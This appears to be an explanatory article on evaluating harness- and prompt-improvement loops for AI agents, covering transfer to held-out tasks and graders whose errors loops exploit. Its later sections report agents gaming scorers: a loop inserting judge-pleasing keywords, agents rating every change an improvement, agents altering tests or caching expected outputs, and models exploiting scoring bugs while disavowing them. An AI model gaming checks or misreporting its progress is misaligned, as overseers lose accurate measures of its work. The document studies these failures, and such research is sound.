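Suppose a software company develops the prompt for its bug-fixing agent on 50 tasks from several code repositories. Eight of the tasks come from a billing program whose tests fail unless a local database is running. The agent usually overlooks this and solves two of the eight. The proposer reads the failed runs and adds a rule: "In the billing repository, start the database before running the tests." The agent now solves six of the eight, which raises its score on the 50 tasks by 8 percentage points.

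If the company reran both prompts twenty times, the average difference would still be about 8 points, so the gain is not luck. But the rule never applies to other repositories, so the gain there is zero. A paired test would not reveal this problem, because it assumes the 50 tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work. The rule will add 8 points to future scores only if 16% of the bugs still come from the billing program.

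A more general rule might have solved the same tasks and helped with others, for example "If the tests fail at start-up, check whether they need a service that is not running." But the score on the 50 tasks gives the company no reason to prefer the general rule. The specific rule may even score higher, because the agent doesn't have to work out which service is missing.

### Five attempts with and without a new harness

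In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing a harness achieves more than trying again. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The tasks include compiling a program and recovering a damaged database. All four methods started from the same harness, which had one tool for running commands, and made five attempts at each task.

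- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the unchanged harness and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** also leaves the harness alone, but gives each attempt a summary of the previous one.
- **Harness evolution** is the usual improvement loop, with five successive harnesses and one run of every task on each. Wang and colleagues used an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), and switched off the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere.
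- **Harness scaling** rewrites the harness separately for each task after every attempt.

In one set of experiments, the methods had no access to the unit tests. The model chose among the parallel attempts, and the other methods used their last attempt or last harness. In the other set, the methods received the pass or fail result of each attempt and could use the tests to choose the final answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models and two runs of each experiment.

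| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did no better than a single attempt with the initial harness, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-5.4 mini's score on the same measurement, in the first row, was 59.4% in one set of experiments and 56.9% in the other.

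The pass@1 column favours parallel sampling because that method's answer is whichever of its five attempts passed the tests, whereas harness evolution's 69.7% comes from single attempts with its best harness. Pass@5 is a fairer comparison because it counts all five attempts for both methods. By that measure, parallel sampling with the initial harness solved 82.0% of the tasks and harness evolution solved 79.0%.

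#### Why the number of attempts must match

Retrying tasks with the unedited initial harness raised the score by 14 points. A loop that runs every task in each of five rounds and counts all tasks solved so far would record this gain even if its edits were useless. Before crediting a gain to a new strategy, a developer should therefore give the old strategy the same number of attempts and the same feedback, including any tests used to choose which attempt to keep.

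Comparing methods with equal budgets on the same tasks leaves out one advantage of a better harness. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task, while the company runs an improvement loop once and can then use the harness on thousands of tasks with one attempt each. This advantage exists only if the harness also works on new tasks.

### An average gain of zero on 34 tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether gains on search tasks carry over to new tasks by splitting Terminal-Bench into 45 search tasks, 10 selection tasks and 34 held-out tasks. They evolved a harness on the search tasks with unit tests available, chose the best version on the selection tasks, and ran it on the held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1% and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average gain was 0.0 points. Each task was run twice, so the result of a single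 run changes the score by about 1.5 points, which is roughly the size of the rise and the fall. With the budget doubled to ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.0%.

A test on 34 tasks can detect only large gains. Suppose the run variance is 0.11, as it was for DeepSWE-preview in one harness. Suppose also that the new harness helps every task equally, which makes the gain easiest to detect. With two runs per task, the measured gain for one model has a variance of (0.11/2 + 0.11/2)/34, or a standard error of 5.7 points. To be detected with 80% power, the true gain must be 2.8 standard errors, or 16 points. Averaging over three models with independent errors lowers the standard error to 3.3 points and the detectable gain to about 9 points. A true average gain of 5 points would reach significance only a third of the time.

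The result therefore rules out a large general improvement but not a moderate one. The selection step was also weak, because a score on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points, which is too large to rank five similar harnesses reliably.

Wang and colleagues interpret the zero as a sign of severe overfitting, meaning that the edits suited only the search tasks. But harness evolution had gained only 2.1 points in single attempts when they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so there was little gain to lose. The edits are better evidence of fitting to particular tasks. In harness scaling, the model wrote facts about individual tasks into the prompt, such as the column names of one dataset and the exact version of a program needed to build one compiler. This is acceptable in harness scaling, which is meant to adapt to single tasks, but such notes would be useless in a shared harness.

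Many edits made under harness evolution were more general. They added instructions to produce a first result early, or stopped the agent from finishing before it had delivered the required files. Wang and colleagues found these edits sensible, but a group of hard tasks remained unsolved because they required specialist reasoning or ran into limits outside the harness. A harness can therefore fail to help on new tasks because its edits have little effect on any task.

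### Large gains within a single game

The same researchers obtained much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it. They started from VISTA, a harness built for these games, with its memory switched off, and allowed up to 2,000 actions per game. Harness scaling let the agent write notes, skills and tools while it played. Compared with sequential refinement, this raised the average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, an increase of about 80% in both cases.

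In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and cleared all six levels in 256 actions. Using fewer actions raises the score sharply, because a level's score depends on the square of the ratio of a human's number of actions to the agent's. Overall, the number of levels completed rose by less than 40% with either model.

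Wang and colleagues started from the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex on five EdgeBench games, which include managing a theme park and exploring a dungeon. Twelve hours of harness scaling raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average improvement of 11%. The score rose in seven of the ten model-game combinations.

Neither experiment tested transfer to other tasks. A tool for comparing symbols in one game doesn't need to work in another, because the agent keeps playing the game it wrote the tool for. The bug-fixing company would be in a similar position if it only ever worked on the billing program.

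### Harnesses that helped on new tasks

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of transfer to new tasks. Its system, HarnessCompass, started with a harness that again had only a tool for running commands. The system evolved this harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers then tested the evolved harness on the other 450.

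HarnessCompass instructs the proposer never to name a task, a test or a piece of the code under repair in an edit, and never to add a program branch that responds to words found only in particular tasks. Each piece of advice must state when it applies, in terms that an agent could check in an unfamiliar library. The general rule about missing services would meet this requirement, but the billing rule would not. The system also asks the agent where the harness hindered it, and keeps only the complaints that the run records support. It develops changes to code and changes to written guidance separately, then merges the useful ones.

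The table shows the percentage of tasks solved as Zhang and colleagues added these parts one by one, with AHE for comparison.

| Version | 50 evolution tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| Restriction on edits | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Restriction and agent feedback | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| Restriction, feedback and merging | 66.0 | 60.4 |

The full system gained 12.0 points on the evolution tasks and 8.8 on the held-out ones, so nearly three quarters of the gain transferred. AHE gained 3.1 points on the held-out tasks, about a third of its gain on the evolution tasks. If two harnesses disagree on a quarter of the tasks, a difference measured on 450 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could easily explain AHE's held-out gain but is unlikely to explain the full system's. Agent feedback raised the score on the evolution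 tasks by 4 points, or two tasks, but lowered the held-out score by 2.6, so a developer who saw only the evolution score would have called it an improvement. Each version's score may also depend partly on its particular search, which makes the effect of any one part less certain than the overall gain.

The split was random, so the held-out tasks came from the same repositories as the evolution tasks. Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, and a random 50 would contain about 23 of them. A habit that suits Django could therefore help on nearly half of the held-out tasks, and the experiment does not show how the harness would do on an unfamiliar repository. The harness did raise the score of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 tasks. The experiment did not compare evolution with retries at equal cost, so evolution may not have been the cheapest way to gain 9 points.

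#### Meta-Harness on other datasets

Lee and colleagues tested Meta-Harness on data further from its search tasks. They searched for a text-classification harness on three datasets, which involved predicting criminal charges, diseases and the ingredients of chemical reactions. On nine new datasets, including product reviews and news, the chosen harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed harness and 67.0% for the model without examples.

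For mathematics, they used 250 search problems to develop a harness that looks up solved problems similar to the one at hand. On 200 new problems, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, one of which they had also used to select the harness. An ordinary keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so most of the gain came simply from looking up examples.

Lee and colleagues' results on TerminalBench-2, the earlier version of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, are not evidence of transfer, because they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They thought splitting the tasks would leave too little to learn from. They did check the harnesses for text copied from individual tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best harness solved 76.4% of the tasks and a strong hand-built one solved 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks.

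#### Evolution on five benchmarks at once

A rule that helps with only one kind of task counts for less when the search uses several kinds. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, evolved harnesses on five benchmarks together, covering terminal tasks, general assistance, questions about office documents, banking customer service and software repair. Each of five rounds used 12 new tasks from every benchmark. The same model solved the tasks and edited its own harness, starting from 49 lines of code. Xu measured the final harness on held-out tasks from each benchmark.

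| Model | Average held-out gain, points | 95% interval | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 9.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 1.5 to 8.6 | 18.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.9 | −2.0 to 6.0 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 | 0.0 |

Three of the four models made large gains on the benchmark where Wang and colleagues found none. The newer models and the small test of 29 held-out tasks may partly explain the difference, but the starting harness probably mattered too. Xu's harness did not shorten long outputs or limit how long a command could run, and all four models added both features within two rounds. These repairs help with almost any task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out.

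Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the evolution. The average score rose by 12.5 points, mostly because of BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents. The starting harness had crashed on 65 of its tasks when a search returned more text than the model could accept. Once the harness shortened such outputs, the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, and its interval included zero.

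GPT-5.6 Luna's harness got worse even though the tasks were varied. To keep long conversations within the model's input limit, the harness deleted old messages, including customers' requests. Without that information, the agent kept repeating its checks, and Luna responded by deleting even more. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Xu's loop accepted any new version that ran without errors and did not compare its score with the old version's.

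### Gains that stopped at related tasks

Even rules that sound general may help with only one kind of work. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from Claude Code running the model LongCat-2.0 and had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the harness for four rounds. The search used three tasks in which an agent makes computer systems more efficient, scored from 0 to 1. Under the resulting rules, which named no particular task, the agent had to find out what the scoring program rewarded, try a larger change when progress stalled, and restore its best version before finishing.

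The average score rose by 0.12 on the three search tasks and by 0.06 on the other system-optimisation tasks. With a different model, GPT-5.5, the gain on such tasks was 0.03. There was no clear gain on other kinds of task, such as developing models or solving puzzles. In a separate experiment on reusing lessons, Li and colleagues saw a sound tactic fail on another task. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned on one task to store results for reuse. It then spent six rounds applying this to a task where almost every input was different, so storing results only added work.

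*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports selective transfer. The system adapts its harness to each new task by consulting records of similar earlier tasks. It improved results on some unfamiliar benchmarks but not all.

Strategies can also fit the search tasks more closely as a loop continues. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses for simulated robots that navigate rooms and move objects, using half of the episodes for search and holding out the rest. In several runs, later versions kept or improved their search score while the held-out score levelled off or fell. The best held-out scores were still well above the starting ones. For the larger of two models, success at moving objects rose from 26.4% to 39.4% on the held-out episodes and from 23.9% to 44.2% on the search episodes. But 39.4% is the highest held-out score of all the versions, so selection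 noise inflates it and a developer could not count on reaching it.

### Conditions associated with transfer

These studies differ in their models, tasks and starting harnesses, and none isolates every factor that might affect transfer. Headroom, the room left for improvement, is the factor with the most consistent support. Gains were largest where the starting harness had basic faults, and Xu's three successful harnesses ended within about a point of Claude Code or Codex on average. A developer who already uses a well-built harness should therefore expect smaller gains. Headroom also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues note that VISTA reports perfect scores on the same 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with the newer Claude Opus 5, so an improvement loop could not raise those scores.

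More varied search tasks are also associated with wider transfer. Li and colleagues used three search tasks of one kind, and the gains were limited to tasks of that kind, while Meta-Harness searched on three different subjects and did well on nine new datasets. When tasks vary, a narrow rule improves the score less, but failures are also harder to diagnose, as Luna's results show.

Detailed feedback helps a proposer find improvements but does not ensure that they work on other tasks. The game-playing agents could see the effect of each action. Meta-Harness's proposer did far better with full run records than with scores alone, but that comparison used accuracy on the search tasks. In HarnessCompass, extra feedback raised the search score and lowered the held-out score until Zhang and colleagues added the merging step.

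The case for selecting on separate tasks rests more on logic than on these experiments. Wang and colleagues tried it with too few tasks and found no gain. HarnessCompass accepted edits based on its 50 evolution tasks, and Xu's loop did not select by score at all, yet both produced harnesses that transferred. Separate tasks can expose bad rules, though they cannot make a proposer write better ones. A comparison on tasks outside each round's batch would probably have revealed Luna's nine-point loss, and the robot researchers recommend considering generalisation when choosing among versions. The separate tasks must also differ from the proposer's tasks in ways that expose narrow rules. If the bug-fixing company selected its prompts on other tasks from the billing program, the narrow rule would still score very well. On repositories that the proposer had never seen, that rule would gain nothing,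 and the general rule could be selected instead.

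## How a loop comes to optimise its grader's errors

Testing on new tasks can expose a rule that suited only the old ones, but not a mistake in the grader if the same grader marks the new tasks. A grader that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still mislead an improvement loop, because the loop keeps the highest-scoring outputs, and outputs that the grader overrates are more likely to be among them.

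Rerunning a strategy usually exposes a lucky score, but a grader's mistake recurs on every run.

### A judge that overrates confident replies

Suppose the shop replaces its script with a judge, a language model that reads the agent's replies and gives each prompt a score from 0 to 10. The judge scores most prompts as the staff would, but it adds 4 points when the replies sound certain. The proposer writes three kinds of prompt.

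| Prompt | Share of candidates | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 25% | 7 | 7 |
| Overconfident | 5% | 4 | 8 |

The overconfident prompts tell the agent never to express doubt, so it promises delivery dates without looking up the order. On a random sample of prompts, the judge would look excellent, because it agrees with the staff 95% of the time and its average error is 0.2 points.

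Now the shop has the judge score n candidates and keeps the top scorer. An overconfident prompt wins whenever there is at least one among the n, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. An ordinary prompt wins only if all n are ordinary, which has probability 0.7ⁿ. The winner's true quality is therefore, on average,

4 + 3 × 0.95ⁿ − 2 × 0.7ⁿ

| Candidates | Winner's average score from the judge | Winner's average true quality | Chance that the winner is overconfident |
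|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.65 | 5.45 | 5% |
| 5 | 6.89 | 5.99 | 23% |
| 16 | 7.55 | 5.31 | 56% |
| 32 | 7.81 | 4.58 | 81% |
| 64 | 7.96 | 4.11 | 96% |

A short search helps, because good prompts are five times as common as overconfident ones and usually turn up first. The true quality of the chosen prompt peaks at five candidates. With 16, the shop's chosen prompt is worse, on average, than one picked at random, although the judge's score has risen by 1.9 points. A loop that writes four candidates in each of ten turns examines 40, well past 16.

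The harm depends on whether an overrated prompt can get the highest score. If the bonus were 2 points, the overconfident prompts would score 6, below the good ones. The judge would be wrong just as often, but a longer search would push true quality up towards 7. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the limiting case, in which a judge adds the same bonus to every output and does no harm because the ranking stays correct.

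### Proxy and true reward in best-of-n selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest proxy score. They treated the large model's score for that answer as the true reward.

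The proxy score kept rising with n, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. The researchers described the true reward with the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the gain in true reward over a single unselected answer. The distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has shifted the answers from those the model usually gives. α is the initial rate of gain, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). As an illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it in a test with up to 60,000.

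If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, they would only slow the rise in true reward. The fall in true reward must therefore come from another kind of error, such as a bonus for certainty, or from unusually large errors.

Proxies that were larger or had more training data delayed overoptimisation and led to a higher true reward after selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers did not make overoptimisation worse. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true reward was about the same.

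#### Later findings

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support, and found that the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence, or d². The formula fitted their measurements closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

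Their idealised model explains the limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about others, so the proxy cannot identify an answer better than the best of those 2M. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of many random answers improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the attainable gain by just 41%. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation does not help and may do harm. Developers can use this rule to decide how far to optimise against a reward model trained on comparisons. It does not apply to a judge that follows a written rubric, because such a judge has no comparable M.

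Researchers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also calls the pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among answers. Wahi, citing Khalaf and colleagues (2025), lists other possible outcomes, including steady improvement and a decline from the start. In the shop, changing the judge's bonus from 4 points to 2 turns a fall into a steady rise, which supports Wahi's view.

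*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a real case that resembles the shop's overconfident prompts. Early in the training of a legal reasoning model, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples had dropped by 43 percentage points. This training changed the model's weights, whereas evidence on loops that edit only prompts comes mostly from practice.

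### Faults in a production judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running prompt-optimisation loops in production. The loops revised prompts for analysing contracts, checking legal compliance and rating code, using ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each.

In an early prototype, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The original instructions gave a mean error of 0.96 points. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, after which the judge returned prose without ratings. The harness entered a 3 for every missing rating without reporting it. A constant 3 is never more than 2 points from the right answer, and it was closer to the experts' average than the original judge's many 4s and 5s. The mean error fell to 0.92, so the loop adopted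 the placeholder rubric, and the problem was caught only by a human audit.

Wahi counts eleven faults in four classes, although the catalogue has twelve entries.

| Class | Faults |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Overrating work that looks tidy; ranking trivial errors above serious ones; failing correct reasoning in unfamiliar words; choosing a score first and justifying it afterwards |
| Scoring machinery | Default ratings for unreadable output; crashing on a changed format; rejecting correct quotations because they are shorter than the reference |
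| Reference answers | Labels inverted by a data-processing bug; a case with an impossible expected answer |
| Reward hacking | Copying cached answers; imitating the judge's preferred phrases; fitting a judge to a few rated examples |

Some of these errors have a consistent direction. One backend service would eventually crash because it never released the memory it used. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the human expert gave it 1. In another case, the judge used the word "defensive" for code that silently discarded all errors. The loop can adapt a prompt to a consistent bias, whereas random mistakes are as likely to lower the prompt's score as to raise it.

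One optimiser found a bias in its judge without any hint from the developers. The judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched a reference and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects in contracts.

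A wrong reference answer did more lasting damage. A data-processing bug had labelled an agreement as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked this as wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A single wrong label thus removed a skill the agent needed for every similar contract, whereas in a test suite it would normally affect only one case.

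These cases show how loops can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Wahi recorded faults while doing other work, used models from a single family, and ran most measurements only once.

### Agents that judge their own progress

A developer can let the agent decide whether its work has improved, without a separate grader. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compares this with two alternatives. In the July 2026 experiment, an agent edited a small website to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated sign-ups from four features: whether the page had a clear call to action, the page's size, the length of its text and the number of steps to sign up. The agent worked in an isolated container and could not reach the simulator.

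The agent, its tools and the starting website were the same in each arrangement. Only the acceptance of changes differed.

- **Self-report:** the loop accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why this was an improvement.
- **A stronger model as judge:** this model read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
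- **An external check:** the loop accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each arrangement had three repetitions of six turns. The website started with 33.3 sign-ups on average.

| Arrangement | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Useful changes rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
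| External check | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 turns, so its reports gave no information about which changes worked. In one self-report run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and adding a clear call to action. The next three added familiar marketing features, such as a customer testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the loop's log recorded all six changes as improvements.

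The stronger judge was more critical, but it still accepted a new banner and a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. Park and Choi attribute these mistakes to missing information. The judge could measure the page's length and size from the files, but the files didn't show how visitors would respond.

They tested this explanation with a second task, in which success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as including an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no useless changes on this task. The agent's own reports were still unreliable, since half of the changes accepted on that basis brought no gain. A judge that reads only the agent's work can therefore be adequate when the work contains the evidence of success.

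The external check also gave the agent more feedback by returning the number of sign-ups. Park and Choi ran another version that returned only the accept-or-reject decision. That version ended with 110.0 sign-ups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback, so most of the benefit probably came from rejecting bad changes.

The experiment was a small pilot, so at best the table is reliable about the direction of the effect. Under the external check, the rate of accepted changes without a gain is zero by definition, because the same measure accepted the changes and defined progress. The size of the other errors depends on the simulator, which penalised the decorative additions that the agent tended to make. Park and Choi also changed their definition of false progress after registering it. The original definition counted only changes with an effect of exactly zero. By that definition, all three arrangements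 had a rate of zero, because every change without a gain that the first two accepted had reduced sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible because it also counts harmful changes, which are worse than ineffective ones.

### A rising score with falling performance in every round

The loops described so far went wrong because a judge misread the work. A grader can also make a loop steadily worse while marking every output correctly within its limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tests with a time limit.

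For example, a test might set ten tasks and fail any answer that arrives after a time limit. The first version of the agent solves all ten, but always too late. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task to meet the limit, but also makes it give up on another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
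| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the test score by one and lowers the true score by one. In the same construction with 2k tasks, the test score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. The proof doesn't depend on chance, hidden test tasks or an agent that tries to deceive the grader. A stricter significance test would not prevent this, because each rise in the test score is real and repeatable.

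The shop could make this mistake if its script marked every ticket that took longer than ten minutes as failed. A revision might speed up simple refunds by dropping a slow search that complicated refunds needed. The pass rate would rise, but customers with complicated refunds, who used to get a late answer, would now get none.

Moser and colleagues suggest using the short limit for everyday comparisons and occasionally repeating the test with a longer one. In the example, version 0 would solve ten tasks under a longer limit and version 1 would solve nine. The longer test works only if its limit gives slow answers time to finish. They do not establish how fast performance could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests. The proof shows only that such a sequence of updates exists, not how often a language model would propose one.

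The same paper proves a broader limit on automatic graders. Suppose a grader always reaches a decision, and a candidate program can run that grader on itself. The candidate can then behave badly if the grader accepts it and well if the grader rejects it, so the grader is wrong either way. Adding randomness does not remove the problem, and hiding the grader only makes such a candidate harder to construct. Time limits do prevent this trick, because the candidate runs out of time before it can finish running the grader. However, the steady decline in the table can still happen under time limits. The theorem does not cover graders that consult a person.

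### Remedies and their gaps

#### Separating proposing, judging and applying

In Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, no component can carry out a change alone. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of the three has tools or access to the test files. A coordinating agent runs the tests, and it applies the edit only if the edit passes a set of mechanical checks and the Teacher approves. The coordinator then reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

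Over about fifty iterations, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher cannot tell from an edit's text how the agent will behave with it, so the rerun was the more important check. The total also includes the empty rubric, even though the paper states elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The study is a field report with no comparison loop, so it does not show how much of the protection came from separating the roles.

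Separating the roles does not correct errors in the score they share. An edit that copies phrases the judge tends to reward would raise the pass rate on the rerun, so the coordinator would keep it. The drafting model also gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections, so it can learn what this particular Teacher accepts. Wahi acknowledges that a draft approved on the third attempt may be an improvement or may only be a closer match to the Teacher's preferences.

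#### Checking facts with code

PROCTOR's mechanical checks confirm that an edited prompt still has the required output format, limit the number of edits and added examples, and search the prompt for instructions to read files or run commands. A failed check overrules the Teacher. The checks take almost no compute. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing an edit took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite took about 45 million.

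Code catches only what its author anticipated. PROCTOR's search looks for known phrases, so an unusually worded instruction to read files would get through. Wahi has no mechanical solution for a judge that ranks trivial errors above serious ones or rejects correct reasoning because of its wording. Code can also introduce errors. Default ratings of 3 rewarded the empty rubric, and the shop's original script rewarded closing tickets too early.

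Checks are more useful when they are based on what happened instead of the agent's account of it. The shop could confirm a refund in its payment records and use its ticket system to see whether the customer wrote again within a week. Such a measure can still be too narrow. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the email verification step and sign-ups rose. The external check counted this as progress, while the judge had reason to object that many of the new sign-ups might be worthless. Real sign-ups are also delayed and noisy, unlike the simulator's, so a shop that accepted every small rise would again be choosing changes partly by luck.

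#### Using a judge from another model family

Language models used as judges tend to favour their own outputs. Park and Choi cite research that linked this preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. A judge from a different model family should reduce this bias. If an optimiser has adapted to phrases that one judge scores highly, those phrases may gain it nothing with another judge.

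The benefit of adding a second judge depends on whether the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose the shop averages its judge's scores with those of a second model. If the second model gives no bonus for certainty, the overconfident prompts average 6 and lose to the good prompts, which average 7. If it adds 3 points for certainty, the overconfident prompts average 7.5 and still win.

There is little direct evidence. Wahi used only one model family and considers repeating the study with others the most valuable next step, but notes that earlier research found similar biases across families. Park and Choi cite a 2026 study by Advani in which no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected agents that had failed but claimed success. Another judge also cannot supply missing information. If the number of sign-ups is not in the files, any model that reads only the files has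 to guess.

#### Calibrating against human ratings

A developer can compare the judge's scores with people's and revise the judge until they agree. Wahi tried this over six rounds on 54 code repositories. Four rounds of changes to the rubric did not raise the share of exact matches above the initial 46.3%, and by the fifth round it had fallen to 42.6%. In the sixth, the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Exact matches rose to 51.9%, and the mean error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points. This change takes little effort and is worth trying, but the judge matched people's scores on only three more repositories than with the original rubric, in a single run.

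The reference ratings were weaker than they appear, because engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories and a model tuned to match those engineers rated the other 39. Wahi also found that a judge tuned on 15 repositories agreed with people on 80% of them, but agreement was only 51.9% when the same instructions were used on all 54. Repeatedly revising a judge on a few ratings overfits it, just as repeatedly revising a prompt on a few tasks does.

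A well-calibrated judge can still fail if the human ratings cover only ordinary outputs. If the shop's staff rated ten random prompts, there would be a 60% chance that none was overconfident and the judge appeared perfect. If they rated the winners of ten searches with 32 candidates each, about eight would be overconfident. Human ratings are therefore most useful on the strategies the loop selects. The shop also has to repeat the ratings after correcting the judge, because the next search may find a different kind of reply that the new version overrates.

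## Cheating on the scoring program

The shop's overconfident prompts won because a judge misread their replies. When the grader is a program, an agent can get a high score more directly, because it often works on the same computer as the tests. A bug-fixing agent can store the expected outputs of the tests it sees instead of writing code that computes them. It can also change the tests or look for a leaked answer key. An evolved program can return something that the scorer measures incorrectly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, who found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it.

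Agents can cheat even when they understand the task. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code. When asked about such strategies, the same models disavowed them and showed that they knew users did not want them.

### How selection spreads an exploit

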